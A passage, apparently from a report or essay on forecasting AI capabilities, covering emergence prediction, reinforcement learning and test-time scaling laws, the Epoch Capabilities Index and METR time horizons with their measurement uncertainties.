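4. Extend the curve down to the handful of examples that a user would put in a prompt. The result is the loss at which a model should show the ability without fine-tuning.

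In an invented case with k = 0.05, α = 1 and C = 1.70, the turning point is at a loss of 2.10 with 3,000 examples, 1.99 with 300, and 1.79 with the six examples in a prompt. A developer whose best small model has a loss of 1.90 can observe the first two turning points and predict the third. A scaling law then gives the compute needed to reach a loss of 1.79.

The researchers used copies of a 3-billion-parameter model to predict jumps in ability that they could check in models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The table shows how far ahead they could predict these jumps, and how much time that equals if training compute keeps growing fivefold a year.

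| Benchmark | Compute ahead | Time ahead |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 4.3× | 11 months |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3.9× | 10 months |
| CoLA (whether a sentence is grammatical) | 2.3× | 6 months |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9× | 5 months |

Snell and colleagues counted a prediction as successful if it came within 0.1 of the true loss, which is a generous margin. According to the newer Chinchilla constants, going from 3 to 13 billion parameters on the same text takes 4.3 times as much compute and lowers the loss by about 0.1. A prediction that barely succeeded could therefore be off by as much as the whole distance it was forecasting ahead. Many of the actual errors were much smaller.

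The researchers also applied the method to APPS, a set of difficult programming problems on which every Llama 2 model scored below 0.2%. It predicted that the ability would appear at around 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. They could not check this because the largest Llama 2 model has 70 billion. Nobody knows exactly why fine-tuning changes the point at which an ability appears, and the researchers warn that the method may work less well for agents, which have to combine many skills.

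As with other forecasts, leaving out the strongest copies of the small model and refitting the curve is a useful check. On GSM8K, one such test failed even though tests with more copies and with fewer copies succeeded, so a single successful test is not enough to validate the forecast.

The hints used by van Adrichem and colleagues, described in the previous section, also make the jump appear in weaker models. Without hints, Delphi models trained with less than about 10²² FLOP score close to zero on school mathematics. When the researchers showed them worked solutions with half the words hidden, models trained with 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP or more scored above 7%. The first visible signs of the ability thus appeared with about a thousandth of the computing power.

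Hints and fine-tuning are hard to compare because Snell and colleagues predicted where scores start to rise, while van Adrichem and colleagues predicted the scores themselves. Using hints to forecast new abilities also requires correct solutions with readable reasoning, which will be harder to find as models take on problems that few people can solve. A weak model may also be unable to use the hints. Delphi models below 10²² FLOP got at most 12% right even when the researchers gave them the whole solution except the final answer.

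A third approach is to examine a model's internals during training. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 small transformers with identical settings and predicted when each would learn to continue a pattern from earlier in the text. Howe based the predictions on a building block of this ability, an attention head that attends to the previous token. This head appeared about 15% of the training run before the ability did, and its timing almost perfectly predicted the order in which the models learned the ability.

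The same sign can also give false alarms. Howe made an artificial language in which looking back one token was useful in itself, and blocked the models from learning the full ability. The sign still appeared in all ten runs. A stricter rule that also checked for other parts of the mechanism gave no false alarms, but writing it requires knowing how the ability works inside the model. Fine-tuning and hints require only a test of the ability, but researchers still have to think of testing for it.

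## Reinforcement learning and longer thinking

Forecasts based only on pretraining compute began to go wrong in late 2024, when developers found two more ways to use compute. They gave models far more reinforcement learning after pretraining and trained them to think for longer, writing out more reasoning before answering. Both methods help most on tasks where a program can check the answer. The gains follow fairly regular curves as long as the training method stays the same, but they could not be foreseen from the pretraining curves.

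OpenAI's o1, introduced in 2024, was the first well-known model trained this way. It was probably built from an ordinary model, GPT-4o. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates that GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much pretraining compute to match o1 on the science questions of GPQA Diamond. o1's extra training probably added less than 20%. When training compute grows fivefold a year, a ninefold increase takes 16 months, so a forecaster who extended the old trend would have expected o1's score more than a year later than it arrived. The ninefold figure is rough, and similar estimates for Anthropic's Claude models ranged from no gain to a hundredfold.

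### How the two methods work

In this kind of reinforcement learning, the developer collects problems with known answers, and the model writes several attempts at each. A program marks each attempt 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. A common method gives each attempt a credit equal to its mark minus the average mark for that problem, and training makes attempts with positive credit more likely. If 4 of 16 attempts are right, the average is 0.25, so each right attempt gets +0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every credit is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

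The model therefore has to solve a problem occasionally before it can learn to solve it reliably. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, attributes this initial ability to pretraining. The underlying model was trained on so much mathematics and code that it could already write plausible solutions, and reinforcement learning made the good ones more likely.

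Longer thinking helps because the model can use what it has already written, for example to find a mistake in one approach and start again. Reinforcement learning makes longer thinking more productive by rewarding attempts that use the extra reasoning well. Epoch AI compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its predecessor and attributed about half of the improvement to training and half to longer thinking, which made the model's output 10 to 20 times longer.

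Automatic grading matters because training requires so many graded attempts. One typical set-up uses 768 attempts for each adjustment of the parameters, so a hundred adjustments require 76,800 grades. A program can compare a number with an answer key or run code against tests, but people could not grade essays at that rate. Longer thinking also helps most when the model can check whether it is getting closer to a solution. Epoch AI found almost no gain from longer thinking on creative writing.

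### An S-shaped curve and its ceiling

The largest public study of returns to reinforcement learning is by Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They used over 400,000 GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour. They described the share of unseen problems that a model solves as

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B),

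where C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, R₀ is the share solved at the start and A is the ceiling that R approaches as compute grows. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is.

In an invented example with R₀ = 0.25, A = 0.65, B = 1 and C_mid = 5,000 GPU-hours, the model solves 45% of the problems after 5,000 GPU-hours, 61% after 50,000 and 63% after 100,000. The tenfold increase in GPU-hours adds 16 percentage points, and the doubling after it adds less than 2.

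In their longest run, Khatri and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems for 100,000 GPU-hours. They fitted an S-curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours, and the rest of the run followed it closely. The S-curve's ceiling was 0.645. They also fitted a power law, the kind of curve used for pretraining loss, to the same results. Its ceiling was 1.0, which would mean that the model eventually solves every problem. When the researchers left out more of the early results, the power law's ceiling dropped to 0.74, while the S-curve's stayed at 0.645. Across three repeated runs of a smaller experiment, the S-curve's ceiling varied by at most 0.015.

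This is a much easier test than OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's loss, which extrapolated across a 10,000-fold increase in compute. Khatri and colleagues extended their curve only twofold, within a single run that had already made most of its gains. In the invented example, a forecaster who expected no progress after 50,000 GPU-hours would have been wrong by only 2 points.

The ceiling applies to one model, one training recipe and one set of problems, so it is not the limit of what reinforcement learning can do. The researchers raised it in several ways. More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer lifted one recipe's ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Allowing up to about 32,000 tokens per attempt instead of 14,000 slowed early progress but raised the ceiling. A larger model, Llama 4 Scout, had a much higher ceiling than the 8-billion-parameter model and overtook it with a sixth of the reinforcement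 learning compute that model used.

Researchers who rely on short trials can therefore pick the wrong recipe, because one that leads early may have the lower ceiling. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic or Not to Critic*, found a similar reversal in over 1,200 training runs. They compared the method described above, which judges attempts against each other, with one that trains a second network to estimate how well an attempt is going. The second network was usually worth the extra compute when compute was scarce. When compute was plentiful, the simpler method could match its results using less compute.

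The best way to divide compute also changes with the budget. In *IsoCompute Playbook*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) varied the number of attempts per problem from 8 to 2,048. The best number rose with total compute and then levelled off, at about 512 on fairly easy problems and lower on hard ones. On hard problems, the extra attempts helped the model find rare successes. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, 16 attempts have a 15% chance of including a success, and 512 attempts have a 99% chance. The plateau depended on the model and the problems, so a developer who changes either has to measure it again.

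Some of the irregularity in reinforcement learning comes from how performance is scored. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained small networks, not language models, to play two games. The average game score rose too unevenly to extrapolate. The researchers then had the networks compete on identical levels and converted the results into Elo ratings, as in chess. The ratings rose by 224 points in one game and 241 in the other for every tenfold increase in compute, and the trend held for runs up to 100 times larger. However, the best network size in one game did not grow steadily with compute, and the researchers doubt that every task has a scaling law.

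### Why the fast pace might have been temporary

In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argued that reinforcement learning had given developers a gain that took little computing power but that they could not repeat. He compared two of OpenAI's charts for o1 on AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students. With 100 times as much thinking, the score rose from about 20% to 80%. With 100 times as much reinforcement learning, it rose only from about 33% to 66%. The gain per tenfold increase was about half as large for reinforcement learning, so it would take about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to match the gain from 100 times as much thinking.

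One reason for the poor returns is that the model learns little from each attempt. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that a token of pretraining text gives a model at most 16 bits of information early in training, and a few bits later. A right-or-wrong mark gives at most one bit for a whole attempt. If the attempt is 10,000 tokens long, the same amount of pretraining text would give 30,000 bits at 3 bits per token.

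Developers could accept such returns because they started with almost no computing power devoted to reinforcement learning. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) says that all of DeepSeek-V3's post-training took 5,000 of 2.788 million GPU-hours, or 0.2%. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives 147,000 GPU-hours for reinforcement learning on the later reasoning model R1, about 5% of what pretraining took. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* had estimated about 20%, so the share is uncertain even for one of the best-documented models.

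The arithmetic is clearest with a share that rises from 1% to 50%. Suppose pretraining takes 99 units of compute and stays there.

| Reinforcement learning | Total compute | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1% |
| 10 | 109 | 9% |
| 99 | 198 | 50% |
| 9,801 | 9,900 | 99% |

The first 99-fold increase in reinforcement learning compute only doubles total training compute, while the next multiplies it by 50. By Ord's rule, each increase improves performance about as much as letting the model think ten times longer.

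The time needed rises just as sharply. OpenAI used about ten times as much reinforcement learning for o3 as for o1, and o3 followed four months later. At that rate, the first 99-fold increase takes eight months. After that, reinforcement learning can grow little faster than the total, so if the total grows fivefold a year, the second increase takes almost two and a half years. Epoch AI had made the same argument in May 2025 and thought the slower phase might begin by 2026.

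Ord's rule rests on thin evidence. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes of the o1 charts, and both charts cover the same mathematics test. A later chart gave some support: scores rose from about 26% to 88% as compute increased 10,000-fold from early o1 to o3. Ord also estimates that a gain as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning compute. This estimate is even less certain, because it multiplies the rule by another rough conversion, between thinking and pretraining.

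Early in 2026, some forecasters applied the argument to a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time. The horizon had doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), but about every three and a half months in 2025 alone, or roughly tenfold a year. They expected the older pace to return in 2026 or 2027. Even then, horizons would stay ahead of the older trend, because two years of the faster doubling would leave them about 11 times as long as two years of the slower doubling, a lead of about two years at the older pace.

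### What happened in 2026

The slowdown had not appeared by late 2026. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports a big jump in time horizons at the start of the year, though the measurement was unreliable. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, two forecasters shortened their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months, one to 4 months and the other to 4.5.

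Later evidence suggests that the leading models have improved at a steady pace. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist examined each company's scores on Epoch AI's capability index. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same only in late 2025. Each company's rate of improvement rose once and then stayed roughly constant.

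This suggests another explanation for the acceleration at Anthropic, which METR attributed mostly to AI's help with research. The gains from large-scale reinforcement learning may have reached Anthropic a year later than OpenAI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but a company can raise reinforcement learning's share of compute by taking it from pretraining, without changing the total. If this explains the acceleration, Anthropic's progress should slow once that share can no longer rise much, whereas it should stay fast or speed up further if AI's help was the cause.

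Ord's cost arithmetic is still sound, and the slowdown may still come. In October 2025, Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not yet spending quite as much on reinforcement learning as on pretraining, which left room for another fairly cheap tenfold increase in reinforcement learning. Outsiders do not know how the companies divide their spending in 2026. But Ord also assumed that the returns would stay the same, whereas Khatri and colleagues had just shown that better training methods and larger models get more out of the same amount of reinforcement learning. Ord correctly identified a gain that developers could make only once, but his argument was a poor guide to the overall pace because other improvements could take that gain's place.

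The effect of longer thinking has already changed in a way that nobody could have predicted from the curves for o1. According to *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026), early reasoning models such as o1 and R1 probably stopped benefiting once they thought for longer than they had in training. Within the past year, developers have begun to build models that keep improving well beyond that length, though perhaps only in some fields. Such a model, trained on attempts of up to 100,000 tokens, might solve harder problems when given a million.

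A forecast of a model's score now has to state how long the model may think. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, for example, each came with five or six settings for reasoning effort (Raschka, 2026, *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*). Cost also matters, because a developer pays for reinforcement learning once but pays for longer thinking with every answer.

### Forecasting the best score for a given pretraining budget

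Models pretrained with the same amount of compute can score very differently after post-training, so *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* forecasts the score that only the best 2% of models with a given pretraining compute exceed. The researchers fitted S-curves to the results of thousands of openly available models on six benchmarks. For 10²⁴ FLOP of pretraining, this score is 83% on a test of following instructions and 42% on GPQA.

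To test whether the boundary lasts, they fitted it to models from one period and checked it against models from the next, up to March 2025. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of newer models below the line stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. A benchmark could meet this standard with 4% of newer models above the line, twice the intended share. Most periods lasted three months, and the tests did not extend to larger amounts of compute. Across all six benchmarks, the S-curve was off by 2.2 points on average, compared with 3.6 for a boundary that ignored compute.

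The boundary for difficult mathematics kept rising, from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end for models with 13 billion parameters. For models of the same size on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU that depends more on knowledge, it rose from 15% to 52%. Developers also trained later models of this size on more text, which probably explains part of both increases. Before post-training, models were already close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro but far below it in mathematics, where post-training could raise scores much more.

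The same study tested another 2,400 models, released up to March 2026. They mostly stayed under the old boundaries, again with mathematics as the main exception. The researchers warn that a new kind of training recipe could raise the boundary at the same pretraining compute. The study's measure of compute also leaves out reinforcement learning, so it covers less of the total as reinforcement learning's share grows.

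A scaling law predicts what more compute will achieve with one training method, but it can't predict the next method. Once a new method exists, forecasters can estimate how much further developers can scale it. Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models* did this in early 2025. R1's reinforcement learning had cost only about $1 million, while leading developers often spent tens of millions on pretraining a model, so developers could scale up reinforcement learning many times over at little extra cost. The essay predicted much better results soon, and Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) later found faster progress on three of four measures. Before a method exists, forecasters can only allow for it by widening the range of their forecasts, especially upwards.

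## Extending trends in overall ability

Forecasters can measure the overall ability of the best models over several years, draw a line through the results and extend it, without considering compute, data or training methods. They don't need to know developers' secret plans, and the trend already includes gains whose causes nobody has identified. But extending the line gives no warning when a shortage of power or money is about to slow progress.

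Forecasters usually fit trends only to models that beat every earlier one on release, because including the smaller and cheaper models released alongside them would lower the trend line. They also need a measure that works for the whole period, and a single benchmark rarely does. As Ho and colleagues note, GPT-1 and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was much more capable. The Epoch Capabilities Index addresses this by combining many benchmarks, and METR's time horizon by using tasks that take people anywhere from seconds to many hours.

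### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Ho and colleagues developed the method behind the index, and an earlier section used their results to estimate training efficiency. They assume that each model has one number for its ability and each benchmark has one for its difficulty, on the same scale. Chess websites do something similar when they rate both players and puzzles. The predicted score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty))).

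A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Each benchmark also has a slope, which sets how quickly scores rise as models improve. The slope is steep if the tasks are about equally hard and shallow if they range from easy to very hard.

The table applies the formula to two invented benchmarks, both with a slope of 4. Ho and colleagues estimated the abilities of the three OpenAI models, and the last row adds a year of progress at the average rate.

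| Model | Ability | Easy benchmark (difficulty 1.6) | Hard benchmark (difficulty 2.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.77 | 66% | 3% |
| GPT-4.5 | 2.09 | 88% | 12% |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 99% | 55% |
| One year after GPT-5 | 3.20 | 99.8% | 92% |

The easy benchmark separates GPT-4o from GPT-4.5 well but is useless for comparing GPT-5 with its successor. The hard benchmark is most useful for comparing models that are too capable for the easy one to separate.

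The formula also lets us compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. Suppose one company publishes only a score of 88% on the easy benchmark, which implies an ability of 2.1, and another publishes only a score of 30% on the hard benchmark, which implies 2.4. The second model is stronger despite its lower score. Nobody knows the difficulties and slopes beforehand, so a program estimates them together with the abilities by searching for the values that bring the predictions closest to 1,324 published scores. Ho and colleagues left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks because those models would do little to link the benchmarks.

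The scale is arbitrary. Adding 1 to every ability and every difficulty changes no prediction, and neither does doubling them all and halving the slopes. The researchers therefore gave WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The published index rescales these units so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150, and one original unit equals about 24 points. The leading models gained 0.55 units, or about 13 points, a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67 units.

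Extending a straight line through the index can give a poor forecast when the pace of progress changes. In Epoch AI's table of scores, GPT-3.5 (March 2022) has 118.6 points and GPT-4o (May 2024) has 128.3, a gain of about 4.5 points a year. At that rate, the best model of November 2025 would have had 135 points. OpenAI's o1-preview passed 135 in September 2024, fourteen months early, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 154 in November 2025. A line through two points is crude, and early scores are very uncertain. But even if GPT-3.5's true score were 104, the bottom of its interval, the forecast for November 2025 would have been only 145.

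### METR's time horizon

METR expresses ability in human working time. Most of its published figures come from a set of 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with written instructions and a program that scores the result. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. An AI agent then attempts each task about six times, and METR fits the curve

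ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × log₂ t,

where p is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes people t minutes, a reflects its ability, and b sets how quickly its chances fall as tasks get longer. The time horizon is the length at which p is 50%, which is 2^(a/b) minutes.

In an invented example with a = 4.8 and b = 0.6, the horizon is 2⁸ = 256 minutes, a little over four hours. The agent succeeds on 77% of tasks that take people about an hour and 23% of tasks that take them 17 hours. Its 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds four times out of five, is only 52 minutes.

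The horizon measures how hard tasks are for people, though it is often taken to be the time an agent can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. At the 50% horizon, an agent's chance of success still varies from task to task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was then about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A thousand separate one-hour problems do not count as a thousand-hour task, since a thousand people could share them out and finish in an hour.

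METR estimates the error in a horizon by repeatedly drawing random samples from its tasks and runs and refitting the curve to each sample. The 95% interval, which leaves out the most extreme 5% of the results, used to extend about twofold in each direction, but became much wider once the best models could do most of the tasks.

### Whether progress has sped up

The growth rate of the time horizon depends heavily on which models a forecaster includes. In January 2026, METR reported these figures for the leading models:

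| Models included | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6× |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 7× |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17× |

A shorter period reflects the current pace better but contains fewer models, so one unusual model can change the slope. The slope also depends on the choice of tasks. METR had just revised its set of tasks, and the doubling time since 2023 had been 165 days with the old set.

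When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, it found that a constant doubling time fitted the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a particular date. It did not use an S-shaped curve because growth showed no sign of slowing, so METR could not estimate from the data where such a curve would level off. Models released over the following year gave forecasters more data.

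In April 2026, Epoch AI compared eight curves on four measures: its own index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, a combined score on several mathematics benchmarks, and a score based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. If the time horizon doubles at regular intervals, its logarithm follows a straight line.

Three of the curves were made of straight lines: a single line, a line that could bend once, and separate lines for reasoning models and all other models. The other five could accelerate continuously, and they ranged from a nearly straight curve to a hyperbola.

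Epoch AI judged the curves by how well they predicted the scores of models left out of the fit. For the index, it first fitted every curve to the models released up to June 2024 and measured how far each curve's predictions were from the scores of models released in the next six months. It then repeated this, adding one model at a time to the fit, until none were left. This test is a better guide to how well a curve forecasts than how closely it fits all the data.

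Progress on the index, the time horizon and the mathematics score clearly sped up rather than following a single straight line, and the pair of lines did best across these three measures. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others, for reasons covered in the previous section. The single straight line did best on WeirdML, which allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools. Developers have not been training models for those conditions. WeirdML also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a change of pace could easily have gone undetected. All three measures that sped up rely largely on programming and mathematics, so the finding may not extend to work that is harder to check.

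Epoch AI also checked whether a different curve would have come out best if individual models had been left out. Several accelerating curves did almost as well as the best one, and Epoch AI concluded that it could not determine a precise growth rate.

Two curves that give almost the same forecast for six months ahead can be far apart after three years. Suppose the best model has 150 points now. One invented curve adds 13 points a year, and another adds 13t + 2t² points after t years. After six months they predict 156.5 and 157, a gap much too small to detect when Gemini 3 Pro's score has an interval of 151.5 to 158.4. After three years they predict 189 and 207, and that 18-point gap is about three quarters of the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

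The paired lines also succeeded partly because of hindsight. Epoch AI tested whether the lines could predict later models, but it chose to separate reasoning models from the rest after seeing how much the distinction mattered. A forecaster in mid-2024 would have had no reasoning models to draw the second line through. The test is good evidence that the pace changed, but weaker evidence that anyone could have forecast the change by picking the right curve.

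Even the date of the change is uncertain. The index began rising faster in April 2024 (see the section on training efficiency), but Epoch AI found that growth in the time horizon didn't speed up until October of that year, and then by just 40%.

In November 2026, METR published results on new tasks that are more open-ended than the old ones and take people far longer. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that models are rapidly getting better at the skills that matter for AI research, and that these skills are becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but the models remain weaker at tasks that require judgement.

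Distant forecasts depend heavily on whether the doubling time keeps shrinking. An AI that could do any task a person can would have an infinite horizon, which is a good argument that growth must eventually be faster than exponential, but there is little data on how much faster. Around the end of 2025, a researcher at METR pointed out that changing only the assumption about how much faster growth becomes could move the arrival of an AI that automates coding from 2028 to 2050 in the AI Futures Project's forecasting model.

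### A one-year forecast worked backwards

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and METR first estimated its time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. A forecaster could predict the best horizon a year later using either the long-run doubling time of seven months or a more recent one of about four. The horizon would grow by a factor of 3.3 in a year at the slower pace and about 8 at the faster one.

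| Starting horizon | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 h 49 min (low end) | 6 hours | 15 hours |
| **4 h 49 min (estimate)** | **16 hours** | **39 hours** |
| 20 h 25 min (high end) | 67 hours | 163 hours |

The forecasts run from 6 to 163 hours, a 27-fold range. The starting point contributes a factor of 11 and the pace only 2.4. The pace matters more over longer periods, and after about two years and nine months it contributes as much as the starting point. The full range is wider than a 95% interval, because a forecast of 6 hours requires both an unusually low start and slow growth, and a forecast of 163 hours requires the opposite.

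In January 2026, METR used its revised tasks to estimate Opus 4.5's horizon at 5 hours 20 minutes, with a much narrower interval of 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes. With these figures, the same calculation gives a range of 9 to 97 hours. The range became less than half as wide in proportion because the revised set had more long tasks, without any new insight into AI progress.

In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes a real forecast made from the same starting point. In January 2026, Cotra expected a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 60% chance that it would fall between 15 and 40. In February, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which was released only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. The slower trend implied about 6 hours by then, and the faster one about 7. By March, Cotra expected more than 100 hours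 by the end of the year.

The 12-hour estimate alone did little to distinguish between the two trends, since its interval of 5.3 to 66 hours included both. Cotra gave more weight to the results on individual tasks. Opus 4.6 solved, at least some of the time, 14 of the 19 software engineering tasks that METR estimated would take people over eight hours. Agents had also written a web browser and a C compiler, which would take one person weeks or months. With ten months to go, a limit of 24 hours no longer seemed plausible.

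When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The slower trend predicted 16 hours for November and the faster one predicted 39, so those tasks could not have shown which was right. The two forecasts can be compared indirectly using the estimate for Opus 4.6, which was 12 hours in February. That would grow to about 31 hours by November at the slower pace and about 62 at the faster one, so the forecast of 39 hours was probably closer than the forecast of 16. But the low end of the interval for Opus 4.6 was 5.3 hours, which would grow to only about 14 at the slower pace, so 16 could still have been right.

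Starting from Opus 4.6 instead of Opus 4.5 raises the forecast for November by a factor of 1.6 to 1.9. Luck may explain part of the latest record-holder's score, so a forecaster should start from a line fitted to many models. Fitting a line helps less than it would if the measurements were independent, because every model attempts the same tasks, and a set that is too easy raises all the horizons together.

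A forecast can also give the date when models will reach a chosen horizon. METR's original trend reached 167 hours, or one working month, in 2030. Starting from the first estimate for Opus 4.5, the horizon would reach that length in November 2028 if it doubled every seven months, or in August 2027 if it doubled every four. The starting horizon is uncertain by a factor of eleven, or 3.5 doublings. This is about two years of growth at the slower rate and 14 months at the faster, so errors in measuring today's models affect the date less when growth is rapid.

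### Equal steps in time may not be equal steps in difficulty

METR assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on METR's 228 tasks and the results of 26 AI systems. They replaced METR's straight line relating difficulty to the logarithm of human time with a curve that could rise at different rates but never fall. The fitted curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. Raising an AI's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

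To check that the flexible curve was not just fitting noise, they divided the tasks into five groups and predicted the results in each from the other four. The new method did better than the standard one on all twelve scores they calculated. Much of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of the new estimates for these models lay outside METR's original intervals.

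A flat stretch like this could make progress appear to accelerate. Tasks that take 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally hard, so if ability grew steadily, the horizon would rise quickly through that range and then slow down again. The leading models passed through this range between 2023 and early 2025, which overlaps with the reported speed-up.

Nguyen and Fithian's results suggest that the problem does not much affect METR's published chart. When they plotted each system's estimated ability without converting it into time, and rescaled the result, it was almost identical to METR's chart. METR's method uses each system's results on all the tasks, so a flat stretch in one part has little effect on its estimates. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth, but they argue that METR may be plotting something closer to a general measure of ability than to a true time horizon.

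Their criticism matters more for the future, because the standard method would not reveal whether tasks that take people weeks are only slightly more difficult than tasks that take days or far more difficult. Forecasters can check this by plotting the difficulty of each new task against the time people need to complete it.

In the same study, an agent's attempts at a single task all succeeded or all failed 83% of the time, compared with the 60% that the standard method would predict if attempts were independent. Running an agent six times on one task therefore gives much less information than running it on six different tasks.

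### Nobody knows exactly how long the tasks take people

METR's timings contain errors in both directions. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) describes how METR pays a bonus to the fastest person on each task and ignores failed attempts, both of which make tasks look shorter than they are. Using an ordinary average of the successful times would raise them by about 25%. The times may also be too long, because METR says professionals who already know a project would be faster than its contractors, who start without any background. Times for the longest tasks are the least certain, because METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the rest.

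*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results with these uncertainties included. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

An error that changes the length of every task by the same proportion does not affect the doubling time. If every task really takes 40% longer than METR estimates, every horizon is also 40% longer, and the horizons still double just as fast. But the doubling time would be wrong if the error grew with the length of the task. For example, if METR's times were right for short tasks but twice as long as they should be for tasks of several hours, a measured rise from 5 minutes to 5 hours would really be a rise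 from 5 minutes to 2.5 hours. That is 4.9 doublings instead of 5.9, so the true doubling time would be 20% longer than the measured one.

The same error distorts the estimated trend more over a short period. If METR's human times are right at one hour but twice too long at five hours, an apparent rise from one hour to five is really a rise to two and a half, and the true doubling time is about 75% longer. The long-run trend is therefore more reliable than the recent acceleration, a concern METR's researchers have also raised. One possible cause of the error is that METR may have given the harder tasks to more skilled people. ErnestScribbler could not test this and asked METR for the data. Until someone has timed people on more of the long tasks, the best evidence that progress sped up is Epoch AI's index, which also shows the acceleration but does not use human times.

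### Benchmarks fill up

A benchmark is a poor measure of models that can solve nearly all of it. On the invented easy benchmark above, a gain of one percentage point near a score of 50% corresponds to 0.01 units of ability, or about a week of progress at the average rate. Going from 98% to 99% corresponds to 0.18 units, or nearly four months. On a test of 200 questions, two errors in the answer key could change the score by the same one point.

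Adding harder benchmarks lets the index measure better models, but the difficulty of those benchmarks is hard to estimate at first. Ho and colleagues suspect that their method makes the newest benchmarks look harder than they are, because few models have done well on them yet. As better models arrive, these estimates change, which can also change the scores of older models. Forecasters should therefore record which version of the index they used, so that their predictions can be checked later.

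METR has to write new tasks and find out how long they take people, which is slow and expensive. Changing the tasks can also alter the trend. In the January 2026 revision, the estimate for an early GPT-4 fell by 57% and the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the growth between them look 3.6 times as large, although neither model had changed. Part of any new doubling time may therefore reflect the new tasks. The clearest way to check is to run several older models on the new tasks and compare the results with their earlier ones.

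It is also unclear what a very long task is. Cotra points out that nobody can usefully split up an hour of debugging, because each step depends on the one before, whereas a project of several months nearly always consists of smaller pieces that different people can work on at once. If every large project were a collection of tasks of two weeks or less, an agent that could reliably do 80 hours of work might be able to complete projects of any size. Cotra doubts that this will fully work, since dividing up a six-month project that cleanly might itself take two months. A colleague proposed instead measuring difficulty by how long a large team would need. For projects longer than about a week or two of human work, a forecast should describe the kind of project as well as the number of hours.

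### An index without a natural unit

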